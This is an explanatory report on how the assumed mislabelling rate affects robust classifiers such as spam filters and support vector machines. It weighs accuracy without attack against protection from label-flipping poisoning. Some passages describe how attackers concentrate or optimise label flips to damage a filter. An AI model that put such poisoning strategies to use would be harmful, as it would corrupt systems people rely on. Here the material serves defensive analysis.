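# Choosing the assumed mislabelling rate in robust learning: protection against poisoning and accuracy without attack

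## Flipped labels and the rate a method assumes

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories. An email spam filter, for example, learns from messages already marked "spam" or "not spam" and then sorts new mail. These marks are its training labels, and at a large email service many of them come from users. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen report in *The War Against Spam* that Google uses clicks on Gmail's "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to help compute senders' reputation scores, and relies heavily on the same clicks to infer new filtering rules.

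People misclassified 3% to 7% of the messages that researchers explicitly asked them to label, according to earlier work cited in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009). Labels from a "report spam" button may be worse, because the service has to assume that an unreported message is legitimate. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it can enter the training data as legitimate mail.

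Some disputed reports are not mistakes. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) deals with messages, such as a shop's newsletter, that one reasonable user would call spam and another would not. These messages have no single correct label, so the share of wrong labels among them is not well defined. In most of the theory of label noise, every example is assumed to have one true label, which the training data may or may not show.

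Other wrong reports are deliberate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, described spammer groups that report masses of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary that Gmail's filter learns. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Data poisoning means feeding a learner corrupted training data to spoil or steer the result. It doesn't have to involve changing labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by crafting messages, with control over only 1% of the training set. Label flipping is a narrower attack in which the attacker changes only the labels of the examples. Label noise is the general term for wrong labels of any origin.

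Wrong labels do their damage through the loss function, the formula that scores how badly a prediction fits a label. Training adjusts the classifier until the average loss over the training examples is as small as possible. Take the hinge loss, a common choice. Write y = +1 for spam and y = −1 for legitimate mail, and let f(x) be the classifier's score for message x, where a positive score means spam. The loss is

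max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

An obvious piece of spam with a score of 3 has zero loss if its label is right, since 1 − 3 is negative. If the label is flipped to −1, the same score gives a loss of 1 + 3 = 4 (own calculation). Training then pushes down the score of that message and of similar messages. The formula gives no way to tell whether a loss of 4 comes from a bad label or a bad classifier.

Robust learning methods change the learning procedure so that wrong labels do less harm, and many require the user to set a parameter first. For example, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) describes a support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can) that requires an assumed probability that any given label is wrong.

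### Three quantities behind one phrase

"Noise rate" can mean three things. The *true flip rate*, ρ, is the share of training labels that are wrong. The *attack budget* is the largest number or share of training labels that an attacker can change. The *assumed rate*, µ, is the mislabelling probability that the user gives to the method, and it may differ from both ρ and the attack budget.

The actual mislabelling rate ρ, the attack budget and the assumed rate µ can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a filter trains on 10,000 reports, and users mislabelled 200 of them by mistake, so ρ is 2%. An attacker holds enough accounts to change 1,000 labels, which is an attack budget of 10%. The engineer sets µ to 20%, so the method assumes that about 2,000 labels are wrong. If the attacker does nothing, ρ stays at 2%, and µ is ten times the actual rate. If the attacker changes 1,000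 correct labels, ρ rises to 12%, and µ is still eight percentage points higher (own calculation).

The attacker's budget depends largely on defences outside the learning method. Bursztein advises services to limit how many examples each user can contribute, so that a small group of accounts cannot supply a large part of the training data. This limit shrinks the budget but does little about honest mistakes. In formal work, the budget can be a number of labels. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) let the attacker change at most L labels, fix L in advance and count every flip equally.

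*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), reports values of ρ from 8.0% to 38.5% for real data sets, though its figures are now several years old. The range is too wide to serve as a guide for any particular data set, and it is hard to tell from the training data alone where in that range the data set falls.

### Random flips and adversarial flips

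A single percentage also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. *Random flips* are label errors that occur by chance, independently of what the learner does. The simplest model is *symmetric noise*, with one rate for all classes. Song and colleagues write T_ij for the probability that an example with true label i is labelled j. Under symmetric noise with c classes, T_ii is 1 − ρ, and T_ij is ρ/(c − 1) for each other label j. Under *class-dependent noise*, the rate of random flips depends on the true class.

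Real people's errors in labelling spam seem to depend on the class of the message. Cormack and Kołcz compared web users' labels for 80,476 messages with careful labels by the organisers of a filtering competition. The users had marked 3,596 of 34,208 legitimate messages as spam (about 10.5%) and 1,939 of 46,268 spam messages as legitimate (about 4.2%). The overall rate of 6.9% fits neither class (own calculation of all three rates). Even a separate rate for each class may not be enough, because the chance of an error can also depend on the message's content, which Song and colleagues call instance-dependent noise. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) tested several ways of making filters robust and found them effective against uniform random noise but much less so against users' natural errors.

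*Adversarial flips* are label errors that an attacker chooses in order to do the most damage to the trained model. They are far more harmful than the same number of random flips because the attacker can concentrate them where they will outvote the correct labels. Suppose the 10,000 messages fall into 100 kinds of 100 messages each, all correctly labelled at first, and the filter adopts the majority label within each kind. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, each kind ends up with about ten wrong labels, the correct label keeps its majority in practically every kind, and the filter makes no errors. An attacker with the same 1,000 flips needs only 51 to overturn the majority in one kind, so they can overturn 19 kinds and make the filter get 19% of the mail wrong (own calculation).

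Real classifiers draw a boundary instead of counting votes, but an attacker can coordinate flips against a boundary too. One attack that Xiao and colleagues built favours examples that the classifier gets right by a safe margin, where a flip turns a hinge loss of zero into a large one. It also chooses flips in the two classes that push the boundary in a common direction, to rotate it as far as possible. They ran this and three other designed attacks against support vector machines on five public data sets, with 500 training examples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the designed attacks raised the error rate to almost 50%, about the same as guessing, while random flips hardly raised it to 30%. On a small artificial data set with a curved boundary, flipping 20 of the 200 training labels raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

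The attacker in these experiments knows the learning method and the entire training set. A spammer with a few thousand accounts knows much less, so the figures poorly predict what an ordinary attack would do. Finding the worst set of flips is computationally intractable, and the four attacks only approximate it, so the figures are not a strict upper limit either.

The difference between random and adversarial flips makes µ hard to choose. A method that treats µ as the probability of a random flip doesn't account for the attacker's skill. If an attacker flips 10% of the labels, setting µ to 10% matches the proportion of wrong labels, but it may still understate the danger if those flips do as much harm as a much larger number of random errors.

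### Premium and protection

Judging a setting requires two measurements, both made on correctly labelled test data. *Accuracy without attack* is accuracy after training on labels that no attacker has changed, though some may still be wrong through honest mistakes. *Accuracy under attack* is accuracy after training on labels that an attacker has changed. The test labels must be correct because errors in them can hide small differences between filters. Cormack and Kołcz point out that if 6% of the test labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% might appear to have one between 5.5% and 6.5%.

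Here are invented accuracies for the filter in the example, at a low and a high assumed rate:

| Assumed rate | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| µ = 2% | 98% | 79% |
| µ = 20% | 96% | 90% |

In this case, choosing the more protective setting lowers accuracy without attack by 2 percentage points (the *premium*) and raises accuracy under attack by 11 points (the *protection*). As with insurance, the user incurs the premium whether or not an attack occurs.

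Both numbers depend on which two settings are compared, and the protection also depends on the attack. If the attacker's budget were 1% instead of 10%, the protection would probably shrink, but the premium would not change. The definitions don't guarantee that either number is positive. With some methods and data, a higher µ may not reduce accuracy when there is no attack, and with others it may fail to protect.

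### An estimate or a degree of caution

The user has to choose µ before training, usually without knowing ρ and therefore which column of the table will apply. An attack may already be under way, may begin after months of honest reports, or may never come. The problem is worse for a filter that keeps learning from new reports, because the share of wrong labels can change between rounds of training. Gmail's filter faced several large campaigns within a few months, and a clean record up to November 2017 would have given little warning of them.

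How to choose µ depends on whether it is meant as an estimate of the mislabelling rate or as a chosen degree of caution. If it is an estimate, the engineer's 20% is a mistake, since the right value is 2% while nobody attacks and 12% if the attacker uses the full budget, and a careful recount of the labels could show the error. If it is a degree of caution, 20% reflects how much accuracy without attack the engineer will give up for protection against an attack that may not come, and a recount that finds 2% does not prove the choice wrong.

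The two readings can call for different values of µ even when an attack is certain. Suppose the engineer learns that the attacker will use the whole budget, so that ρ will be 12%. As an estimate, µ should then be 12%. But the attacker will choose 1,000 of those 1,200 wrong labels for their effect, so a method built for random flips may not give its best accuracy under attack at µ = 12%. The best value could be higher, by an amount that depends on the method.

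People who work on the same system but interpret µ differently can undo each other's work. Suppose an engineer inherits the filter, audits the reports, finds that 2% are wrong, and lowers µ from 20% to 2%. The new value is a better estimate of the share of wrong reports. In the invented table, the change raises accuracy by two points without an attack and lowers it by eleven under attack.

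## A support vector machine with an assumed flip probability

The effect of µ on accuracy depends on how a method uses µ. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, by Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, proposes a correction for support vector machines in which µ appears in only one place, so its effect is easy to follow.

A support vector machine compares examples in pairs. The user chooses a kernel, a function k(x, z) that measures how alike two examples are, and computes it for every pair of training examples. The resulting square table is the kernel matrix K, with entries K_ij. Training gives each example i a weight α_i between 0 and an upper limit C, and the classifier then scores a new message x as

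f(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b,

where the constant b sets the threshold between the classes. Each training message pulls the scores of similar messages towards its own label, and α_i sets the strength of the pull. Examples with a weight above zero are called support vectors. Often they are a minority, and the user could delete all the others without changing the classifier. The user also chooses C. A high C makes training try hard to fit every label, while a low C accepts some misfits.

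Training looks for the weights that minimise

½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j Q_ij − Σ_i α_i, where Q_ij = y_i y_j K_ij,

under the condition that the two classes receive the same total weight. Q is the label-kernel matrix, and the correction changes nothing else.

### Shrinking the matrix

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov assume that each label flips independently with probability µ. A flip multiplies y_i by −1, so on average the label is multiplied by (1 − µ) − µ = 1 − 2µ. An off-diagonal entry of Q, y_i y_j K_ij, contains two labels that flip independently, so on average it is multiplied by (1 − 2µ)². A diagonal entry stays at K_ii because y_i · y_i is 1 whether or not the label has flipped. The method replaces Q with the matrix of these averages and runs an ordinary training program on it.

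The shrinking factor can also be written as 1 − S, where S = 4µ(1 − µ). The last column of the table gives a ratio, calculated for this report, that measures the strength of the correction.

| Assumed rate µ | Factor on off-diagonal entries, (1 − 2µ)² | S | S/(1 − S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |
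| 0.49 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 2,499 |

An assumed rate of only 5% reduces every off-diagonal entry of the matrix by 19%. Values of µ above 0.5 are redundant, because µ and 1 − µ give the same matrix.

### A penalty on uneven weights

The corrected matrix is the old one multiplied by 1 − S, with S · K_ii added back on the diagonal. Rescaling the weights to β_i = (1 − S)α_i and multiplying the whole objective by 1 − S gives (own calculation)

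½ Σ_i Σ_j β_i β_j Q_ij + ½ · S/(1 − S) · Σ_i K_ii β_i² − Σ_i β_i,

with each β_i between 0 and (1 − S)C. The first and last terms are those of an ordinary support vector machine. The middle term is new, and it penalises the squares of the weights. Two weights of 2 and 0 have squares that add up to 4, while two weights of 1 have the same sum but squares that add up to only 2. Training therefore spreads the weight over more examples, and more strongly so as µ rises.

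In a small invented example (own calculation), the weights become more even as µ rises. Three spam messages lie on a circle of radius 1, at −60°, 0° and 60°, and three legitimate messages lie exactly opposite them. The kernel is the ordinary inner product, and C is at least 1. An ordinary support vector machine gives the two outer messages of each class a weight of 1 each and the middle ones, which lie well away from the boundary, a weight of 0. These weights are the same at µ = 0.1, and the middle messages gain weight only once µ passes about 0.15. At µ = 0.25 the middle messages have a weight of 0.44 and the outer ones 0.89. At µ = 0.45 the weights are 0.97 and 0.99 respectively.

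This protects against flips because a flipped label does the most damage when its example has a large weight. With C = 100, an ordinary support vector machine may give a flipped message a weight of 100 while many correctly labelled messages have a weight of zero. When the corrected matrix is used with µ near 0.5, equal class sizes and diagonal entries of 1, every message has a weight of about 1, so a flipped message has no more influence than a correctly labelled one.

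Regularisation is a penalty that makes a classifier simpler or more stable but less closely fitted to the training labels, and many methods use it for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) compares the correction with the least-squares support vector machine, an older variant that squares the errors and so gives every example a nonzero weight. If the limits 0 and C on the weights are removed and all diagonal entries equal 1, the corrected problem becomes exactly the least-squares one, with a coefficient of (1 − S)/S on squared errors (own derivation). An assumed rate of 25% corresponds to a coefficient of one third. An engineer who picks that coefficient because it tends to work well will therefore train nearly the same classifier as one who believes that a quarter of the labels are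 wrong.

This is a reason to treat µ, at least in this method, as a degree of caution. A user can choose a high value without believing that many labels are wrong, just as they can with strong regularisation in other methods.

### The limit near one half

As µ approaches 0.5, the off-diagonal entries vanish from training, leaving a simple explicit rule. The following derivation, which is not from the 2011 paper, requires all diagonal entries to equal the same number κ. This holds for the commonly used Gaussian kernel, where κ is 1.

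In the limit the objective is ½κ Σ α_i² − Σ α_i, and the two classes must still have equal total weight. Replacing each weight in any permitted set by the average for its class leaves the totals unchanged and keeps every weight at or below C, but it lowers the sum of squares unless the weights in each class were already equal. The best solution therefore has a single weight for all spam and a single weight for all legitimate mail.

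Now write φ(x) for the list of features behind the kernel, so that k(x, z) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z). If each class has total weight T, the direction along which the classifier scores messages is

Σ α_i y_i φ(x_i) = T · (m₊ − m₋),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average feature lists of spam and of legitimate mail. The rule scores a message along the line between the two class means, and C affects only the scale T.

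If the classes are the same size and C is so large that no weight reaches it, the optimality conditions place the threshold b halfway between the class means, provided that the user scores new messages with the same shrunken kernel. Each message then goes to the class with the nearer mean. If the classes differ in size, the threshold from the corrected problem favours the larger class as µ nears 0.5, so the user would do better to set b separately.

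The shrunken part of the matrix is certain to be negligible once (1 − 2µ)² · n is far below 1, where n is the number of training examples. With more examples, µ must be closer to 0.5 to guarantee this. For 400 examples, the product is 4 at µ = 0.45 and 0.16 at µ = 0.49 (own calculation), so two values of µ that look almost the same can give different classifiers.

The class-mean rule works well under random flips. Suppose the classes are equally large and a share ρ of the labels flips at random. The messages marked as spam are then a mixture of 1 − ρ real spam and ρ legitimate mail, and the reverse holds for the other class. The difference between the observed means is, on average, (1 − 2ρ) times the true difference, so it is shorter but points the same way. Even at ρ = 40% the direction is right on average, but the difference is only a fifth of its true length, so chance errors will disturb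 the direction more when there are few examples.

An attacker can do more harm than random flips, because the attacker's flips need not average out, but the harm is limited. With κ = 1, equal classes and class means a distance of 1 apart, an attacker who flips 10% of the labels, half of them in each class, can tilt the direction by at most about 24° (own calculation). If the means are only 0.4 apart, the same bound no longer rules out the attack cancelling the difference between them entirely. The protection is therefore strongest when the class means are far apart.

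The class-mean rule ignores the shape of the classes, which can make it less accurate. Suppose both classes form long, thin clouds that lie side by side, slightly offset along their length. The best boundary runs lengthwise between them. The class-mean rule draws its boundary at a right angle to the line between the two averages. This boundary may cut across both clouds and misclassify their ends, even when every training label is correct. If the clouds are round and equally wide, the class-mean direction is the best one and the rule loses no accuracy.

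### When the correction makes a difference

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov showed, in what they called a preliminary investigation, that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert the training of a support vector machine. Xiao and colleagues later described the attacker as generating many candidate sets of label flips and keeping the set that raises the test error most.

The correction changes the classifier most at high values of C (own derivation). In an ordinary support vector machine, any example on the wrong side of its margin gets the maximum weight. With the correction, the weight grows in proportion to the misfit and reaches its maximum only when the misfit reaches S · C (for diagonal entries of 1). With µ = 0.1 and C = 0.1, this threshold is 0.036, so nearly every example with a misfit still gets the maximum weight, and the correction does little more than lower C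 from 0.1 to 0.064. With C = 100, the threshold is 36, far above most misfits, and the weight of almost every example changes. A low C also evens out the weights without any correction, because many examples reach the maximum together. With classes of equal size and C close enough to zero, they all do, and the ordinary machine gives the same class-mean direction as µ near 0.5. A cautious user can therefore get much the same result by lowering C.

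Whether a setting near 0.5 protects the classifier should depend on the data. If the line between the class means is a good direction for separating the classes, label flips will shift it only gradually. If it is a poor direction, holding it steady helps little, so giving up a lot of accuracy without attack does not necessarily add much protection.

Such a setting is likely to reduce accuracy without attack only slightly when the data have many features and few examples. Suppose there are 300 features and 400 training samples. To adapt a boundary to the shape of the classes, a learner has to estimate how the features vary together, and 300 features have 45,150 variances and covariances (own calculation). With 400 samples those estimates are poor, so a rule that uses only the two class means loses very little accuracy, and none if the classes are also round.

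The same numbers help to explain why a support vector machine with a high C is so vulnerable to flipped labels in such data. In 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost every labelling of 400 points in general position (own calculation). Unlike the class-mean rule, a support vector machine can therefore fit flipped labels as perfectly as correct ones, and it will if C is high enough.

### A heuristic with a rate fixed in advance

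The correction is a heuristic, and the argument for it has at least two gaps. First, flips would also change the labels in the condition that balances the total weight of the classes, but the method averages only Q and leaves that condition unchanged. Second, the method finds one set of weights for the average matrix, whereas a support vector machine trained on flipped labels would adapt its weights to those particular flips. The average of these adapted weights generally differs from the best weights for the average matrix.

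The user must also choose µ before training. Ordinary cross-validation (testing on parts of the training data held back in turn) can be misleading because the held-back labels may also be wrong.

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) later found little benefit from the correction, which they used as a baseline for their own defence. Their defence trains a support vector machine against label flips from a simulated attacker. One of their data sets, Moon, is artificial and has two features. They trained on 500 examples with a Gaussian kernel and C = 10, and flipped the labels of points far from the boundary of a simple linear classifier. The accuracies at the end of training, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

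| Labels flipped | Ordinary support vector machine | With the corrected matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points when no labels were flipped, and it improved accuracy at only one level of flipping, by 0.6 points. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews marked as positive or negative, both methods scored 91.13% without flips, but the correction was 0.1 to 0.7 points behind at every level of flipping from 10% to 40%.

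These results count more against setting µ to the estimated flip rate than against setting it high as a precaution. Bal and colleagues matched µ to the level of flipping in each data set, so they did not try a rate close to 0.5 on lightly poisoned data. Even µ = 0.4 may be far from the class-mean limit on IMDB, since (1 − 2µ)² · n is 800 for the 20,000 training reviews (own calculation). In the first row of the table, where no labels were flipped, a matched µ would have been zero, the correction would have vanished, and the two methods should have agreed. They differed by 2.8 points, which suggests that µ was above zero in that run or that something else differed.

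Bal and colleagues also object to the assumption that labels flip independently and with equal probability, which an attacker has no reason to follow. This is a sound criticism of the derivation but a weaker argument against using the method, because the penalty on uneven weights limits the influence of each example regardless of why a label is wrong.

### Even weights without a flip rate

In the same year, Nelson, Biggio and Laskov (2011) pursued even weighting another way in *Microbagging Estimators*. Bagging means training many classifiers on different samples of the data and combining them, which tends to even out the influence of single examples. The paper takes this to an extreme by training one widest-margin classifier on each pair of training points. For a pair from opposite classes, that classifier is the boundary halfway between the two points. The combined classifier's weights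 are computed directly from the distances between points, without the usual search for the best α. The method is related to the class-mean rule. Averaging the plain differences between all spam and all legitimate examples gives exactly m₊ − m₋, while widest-margin classifiers give close pairs more weight (own calculation).

Giving every example a similar weight lets wrong labels keep their share of the influence. Weerasinghe and colleagues instead gave each example its own upper limit on weight, which is lower if the data around it look more like the surroundings of attacked examples than of untouched ones. This can work better than even weighting if the examples with lower limits are usually the attacked ones, but unlike even weighting, it needs a way to tell the two kinds of surroundings apart.

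In 2017, Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination*, returned to the 2011 correction. They knew of no other countermeasure made specifically for label-flip attacks, but they criticised it as heuristic and as dependent on a reliable estimate of the share of flips. Their replacement contains no µ. It scores messages as g(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i) + b, where α_i may now be negative, and chooses the weights to minimise

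max_i |α_i| + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i)).

The first term, called the infinity norm, is the size of the largest weight. Increasing the size of a smaller weight doesn't raise this term until that weight passes the largest, so training can fit the data with the lowest value of the term by using many weights of about the same size.

Demontis and colleagues support this choice with a theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor. Under mild conditions, training a support vector machine to withstand the worst disturbance of the training features is equivalent to adding a particular penalty, which is the infinity norm if the disturbance is concentrated in a few places. A label-flip attack is also concentrated, because it changes only some of the examples. But the theorem is about changes to features, and a flipped label changes y_i in the loss while leaving the kernel values as they are. Applying the theorem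 to labels is therefore an analogy, and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

In one of these, the two classes were round clouds of points in two dimensions, with 60 points for training and 40 for testing. An attack with full knowledge of the classifier flipped 18 of the 60 labels, or 30%. The test errors were:

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary support vector machine | 3% | 60% |
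| Corrected kernel matrix | 5% | 48% |
| Least squares | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity norm | 3% | 15% |

By these figures, the 2011 correction raised the error by 2 percentage points without an attack and lowered it by 12 under attack. With only 40 test examples, the 2-point increase amounts to a single extra misclassification. The best possible rule would misclassify about 8% of such data in the long run (own calculation), so errors of 3% are partly due to luck. Demontis and colleagues also set C to 1 for the first two methods and to 0.01 for the others, which may explain part of the difference.

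The value of µ used for the correction in this comparison is unclear. The paper gives S = 0.1 and defines S as µ(1 − µ), without the factor 4 of the 2011 paper, which would make µ about 11%. But it reports S = 0.5 for other experiments, which is impossible under that definition because µ(1 − µ) cannot exceed 0.25. If the experiments used the 2011 definition, µ was below 3% (own calculation of both rates). Either value is far below the 30% of labels that the attack flipped. The example therefore shows the correction at a low setting, on round clouds that the class-mean limit would have suited well.

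The other experiments used six public data sets and a collection of about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files, each described by how often it called each of 736 JavaScript functions. Demontis and colleagues ran every method at several values of C, with up to half of the labels flipped, either at random or by the attack. On the six public data sets, the least-squares and infinity-norm machines were the most secure under both kinds of flips, and did best at low C, where regularisation is strongest. On the PDF files, the infinity-norm machine had the highest accuracy under the attack. A user of this method no longer has to assume a flip rate but must still choose how much regularisation to apply, and the best C varied between data sets.

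## What a rate set too low or too high does

In the corrected support vector machine, a µ near 0.5 gives every label about the same influence. A high µ can have the opposite effect in methods that use it at a different point in training. In one well-known loss, a µ of 0.45 gives every label, right or wrong, ten times as much influence on an undecided prediction as it would have without a correction.

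### A loss that is right on average

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed a loss in which random flips cancel out on average. Take two classes with symmetric noise. Write ℓ(y) for the loss of a prediction if its label is y, and ℓ(−y) for the loss of the same prediction if its label is the opposite. In place of ℓ(y), training uses

[(1 − µ) ℓ(y) − µ ℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2µ),

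where y is the label in the training data. The subtracted term makes up for the examples whose true label is the opposite one. If µ equals ρ, the average of this expression over the random flips is exactly the ordinary loss on the true label, so statisticians call it an unbiased loss.

If µ differs from ρ, something is left over. A label is right with probability 1 − ρ and wrong with probability ρ, and a wrong label swaps the two losses in the formula. Adding up both cases in these proportions gives (own calculation)

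(1 − ρ − µ)/(1 − 2µ) · ℓ(right label) + (ρ − µ)/(1 − 2µ) · ℓ(wrong label).

The two weights always add up to 1. With a true flip rate of 10%, they are:

| Assumed rate µ | Weight on the right label | Weight on the wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

When the assumed mislabelling rate µ is zero, a tenth of the training effort goes into fitting wrong labels. When µ is 0.3, the wrong label has a negative weight, so training pushes the model as far from that label as possible.

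The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the classifier's score in favour of the label. For a message whose true class is beyond doubt, the averaged corrected loss is log(1 + e^(−s)) + w·s, where s is now the score in favour of the true class and w is the weight on the wrong label (own calculation). At µ = 0, this loss is lowest when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 90%, so the classifier stays less confident than it should be. At µ = 0.1, the loss falls towards zero as the score grows, as it would with clean labels. At µ = 0.3, every extra point of score lowers the loss by at least 0.5 without limit, so the scores grow until training ends or a penalty stops them.

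On actual training data, such a runaway can occur when a classifier agrees with more than a share 1 − µ of the observed labels. If it gives every message a score of +s or −s, its corrected logistic loss then falls without limit as s grows (own calculation). If ρ is 10%, a perfect classifier agrees with about 90% of the observed labels. At µ = 0.3 the threshold is 70%, so the perfect classifier exceeds it, and so do many mediocre ones. At µ = 0.05 the threshold is 95%, which a classifier can exceed only by memorising some of the wrong labels. Memorisation can therefore cause a runaway at any µ, but an overestimate makes one possible without memorisation. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, left this type of correction out of their main analysis because its negative weights make the loss unbounded below and training prone to collapse.

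Even when µ is correct, a larger value weakens the guarantee on accuracy. Natarajan and colleagues proved an upper limit on how far the trained classifier can fall short of the best one available. The limit applies only when µ is correct, and its main term is proportional to the steepness of the corrected loss. Their bound on the steepness grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2µ) under symmetric noise. For linear classifiers with weights of limited size, the main term also shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2µ)² times as many examples as at µ = 0. That is about 1.6 times as many at µ = 0.1 and 25 times as many at µ = 0.4 (own calculation).

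### Passing predictions through the assumed noise

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the unbiased loss to any number of classes under the name of backward correction. They also proposed an alternative, forward correction, which leaves the loss formula alone and changes the prediction that goes into it. Suppose a network gives a message a probability p of being spam. If labels flip with probability µ, the probability that the message carries a spam *label* is

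µ + (1 − 2µ)p.

Training compares this converted figure with the labels in the data. After training, the user drops the conversion and reads off p.

With enough data, the converted figure settles at the frequency of spam labels among similar messages. Suppose messages of a certain kind are spam 90% of the time and ρ = 0.1. Then 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 82% of them are labelled spam. The network outputs p = (0.82 − µ)/(1 − 2µ), which is 0.82 at µ = 0 and the correct 0.9 at µ = 0.1. At µ = 0.3 the formula gives 1.3, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the network outputs 1 (own calculation). With this µ, it does the same for every kind of message that is truly spam more than 75% of the time. The unbiased logistic loss has the same target of 1.3 but no cap at 1, which also explains why its scores grow without limit.

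These errors matter whenever someone acts on the probability itself. Suppose a mail service deletes a message only if the filter gives it at least a 95% chance of being spam, and ρ is again 10%. With µ at 0 or 0.05, no message reaches 95%, so the service deletes nothing. With µ at 0.3, it deletes messages whose true chance of being spam is as low as 72.5% (own calculation).

An experiment without any correction shows the effect of setting µ too low. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model called Laya, which reads a message and a question with fixed options and gives each option a probability. A large language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri replaced some training labels with wrong ones and tested Laya on 1,065 examples whose labels they did not change. The mean confidence in the table is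 the average probability of the option Laya chose, calculated here from their reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20%, with a similar option | 79.4% | 72.2% |

Without added noise, the model was overconfident by 6.6 points. With 10% of the labels replaced at random, its accuracy hardly changed, but its confidence fell below its accuracy, and the gap reached 24.3 points with 40% replaced. The drop in confidence roughly fits the formula, by which an uncorrected learner's confidence should shrink to about 1 − ρ times its clean value when there are many options. That would be 84%, 75% and 56% for the three rates of random noise (own calculation), and the measured values are two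 to four points lower.

The study has two limitations. Each figure for noisy data comes from a single training run, while the first row averages four. Laya's training program also adjusts the model's confidence using a held-back part of the training data, which contained wrong labels in the noisy runs. Khan and Misri could not separate the effect of those wrong labels from the effect of noise in the main training set.

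### When a wrong rate changes decisions

Many users need only the decision, spam or not spam. With symmetric noise, an ideal learner makes the same decisions at any assumed rate µ below 0.5, because correcting for µ never moves the estimated share of spam among similar messages from one side of one half to the other. If the actual mislabelling rate ρ is also below 0.5, the share of spam labels among those messages is above one half exactly when the true share of spam is.

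Real learners can fall short of this ideal. Patrini and colleagues point out that, according to earlier theory, a flexible model with enough data can withstand almost any level of symmetric noise, while a linear model can end up close to random guessing under mild noise.

Class-dependent noise can mislead even an ideal learner. Let ρ₊ be the share of spam that carries a "not spam" label and ρ₋ the share of legitimate mail that carries a "spam" label, and let µ₊ and µ₋ be the rates that the user assumes. Natarajan and colleagues worked out where the decision threshold ends up if the user ignores the noise. Extending their result to any assumed rates, the learner calls a message spam if its true probability of being spam is above (own derivation)

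1/2 + [(ρ₊ − ρ₋) − (µ₊ − µ₋)] / [2(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)].

Suppose an engineer fears that spammers will report their own mail as "not spam" and assumes that 40% of spam labels have been flipped this way, so µ₊ is 0.4 and µ₋ is 0. If all the labels are in fact correct, the threshold for blocking a message falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the filter blocks messages that are up to 70% likely to be legitimate. This reduces accuracy without attack, and more data will not help, since the threshold is wrong even for an ideal learner.

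The formula depends only on the difference between the two assumed rates, so a single µ for both classes cannot correct a threshold that unequal flip rates have moved. Cormack and Kołcz's web users mislabelled 10.5% of legitimate mail and 4.2% of spam. If errors occurred at these rates and at random within each class, an uncorrected filter's threshold would be about 0.46, and no symmetric µ would change it (own calculation).

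Natarajan and colleagues' second method multiplies the losses of examples labelled spam by 1 − α and those of the other examples by α, where α = (1 − µ₊ + µ₋)/2. If the two assumed rates, µ₊ and µ₋, are equal, α is one half and the method is the same as ordinary training. A user who ignored the noise would have lost little accuracy on "banana", an artificial data set with two features. An ordinary support vector machine scored 90.8% on it without noise, 90.6% with 20% of the labels flipped at random and 88.5% with 40% flipped.

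Results on image recognition fit the same pattern. Feng and colleagues list accuracies for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under symmetric noise of 20% to 90%, forward correction was at most 0.4 percentage points better than training without a correction. When 40% of the labels flipped between similar classes, such as horse and deer, it was 2.2 points better (87.2% against 85.0%).

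In Khan and Misri's experiment, replacing 20% of the labels with one similar option lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 for random replacements. They acknowledge that this difference may be exaggerated because they used the test examples to decide which options counted as similar. If a fifth of the labels for option A turn into B, and B's own errors go to a third option, a learner that doesn't correct for the errors picks A over B only when A's true probability is above about 57% (own calculation).

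### Tests with a deliberately wrong rate

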